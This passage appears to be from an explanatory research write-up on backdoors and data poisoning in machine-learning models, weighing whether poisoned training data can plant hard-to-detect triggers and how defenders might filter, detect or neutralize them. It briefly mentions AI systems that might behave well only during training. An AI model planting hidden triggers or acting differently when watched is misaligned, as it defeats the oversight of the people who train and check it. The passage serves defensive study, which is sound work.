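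If crafted inputs could steer ordinary training toward weights the attacker chose, the attacker would have the power that the cryptographic constructions require. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness in this way, but the theorem does not rule one out. Training data alone therefore cannot plant such a backdoor if the rule enters only through labels, but it is unknown whether it can if the attacker can also optimize the inputs.

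### A defender who has only the training set

If the defender trains the model with trustworthy random numbers, an attacker can't tamper with the randomness or the weights, and can influence the model only through data that the defender can inspect. But reconstructing a rule from labeled triggers is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists, because a defender who has labeled triggers already knows that one does.

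A defender who had the rule could easily find the poisoned examples. Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and the reconstructed rule misses 5% of triggers and wrongly flags 5% of other documents. Deleting everything it flags would remove about 50,000 clean documents and leave about 12 poisoned ones. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor. A filter can therefore be useful even if most of the documents it removes are clean.

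To learn the rule, the defender has to know which training examples are triggered. They are easy to find if the attacker's output is distinctive. If poisoned documents suddenly turn into gibberish, for example, the defender can collect them and learn the rule from them, or delete them.

The defender's task is much harder if the attacker's output is an ordinary label. Suppose 5,000 images of real airplanes and 150 images of trucks and frogs containing the trigger are all labeled "airplane". A network trained on these labels learns to label an image "airplane" if it shows an airplane or contains the trigger. The defender still has to separate the two groups by checking the labels, searching a trained network for triggers or assuming something about how the groups differ. Kaneko's theorem starts with the groups already separated, so it does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, who argue that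 detecting a backdoor from the training set alone requires assumptions.

The cryptographic results do not show that this separation is hard, because their attackers put the secret into the model by means other than the training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training data might reveal a trigger even in an obfuscated model, but they are discussing AI systems that might learn to behave well only during training, and they do not offer a method.

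A defender may also be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible when the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. For example, if the correct function f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). The defender can choose r at random and run the model on x + r and r, but never on the triggered input x. Nobody knows of a similar formula for recognizing the objects in photographs.
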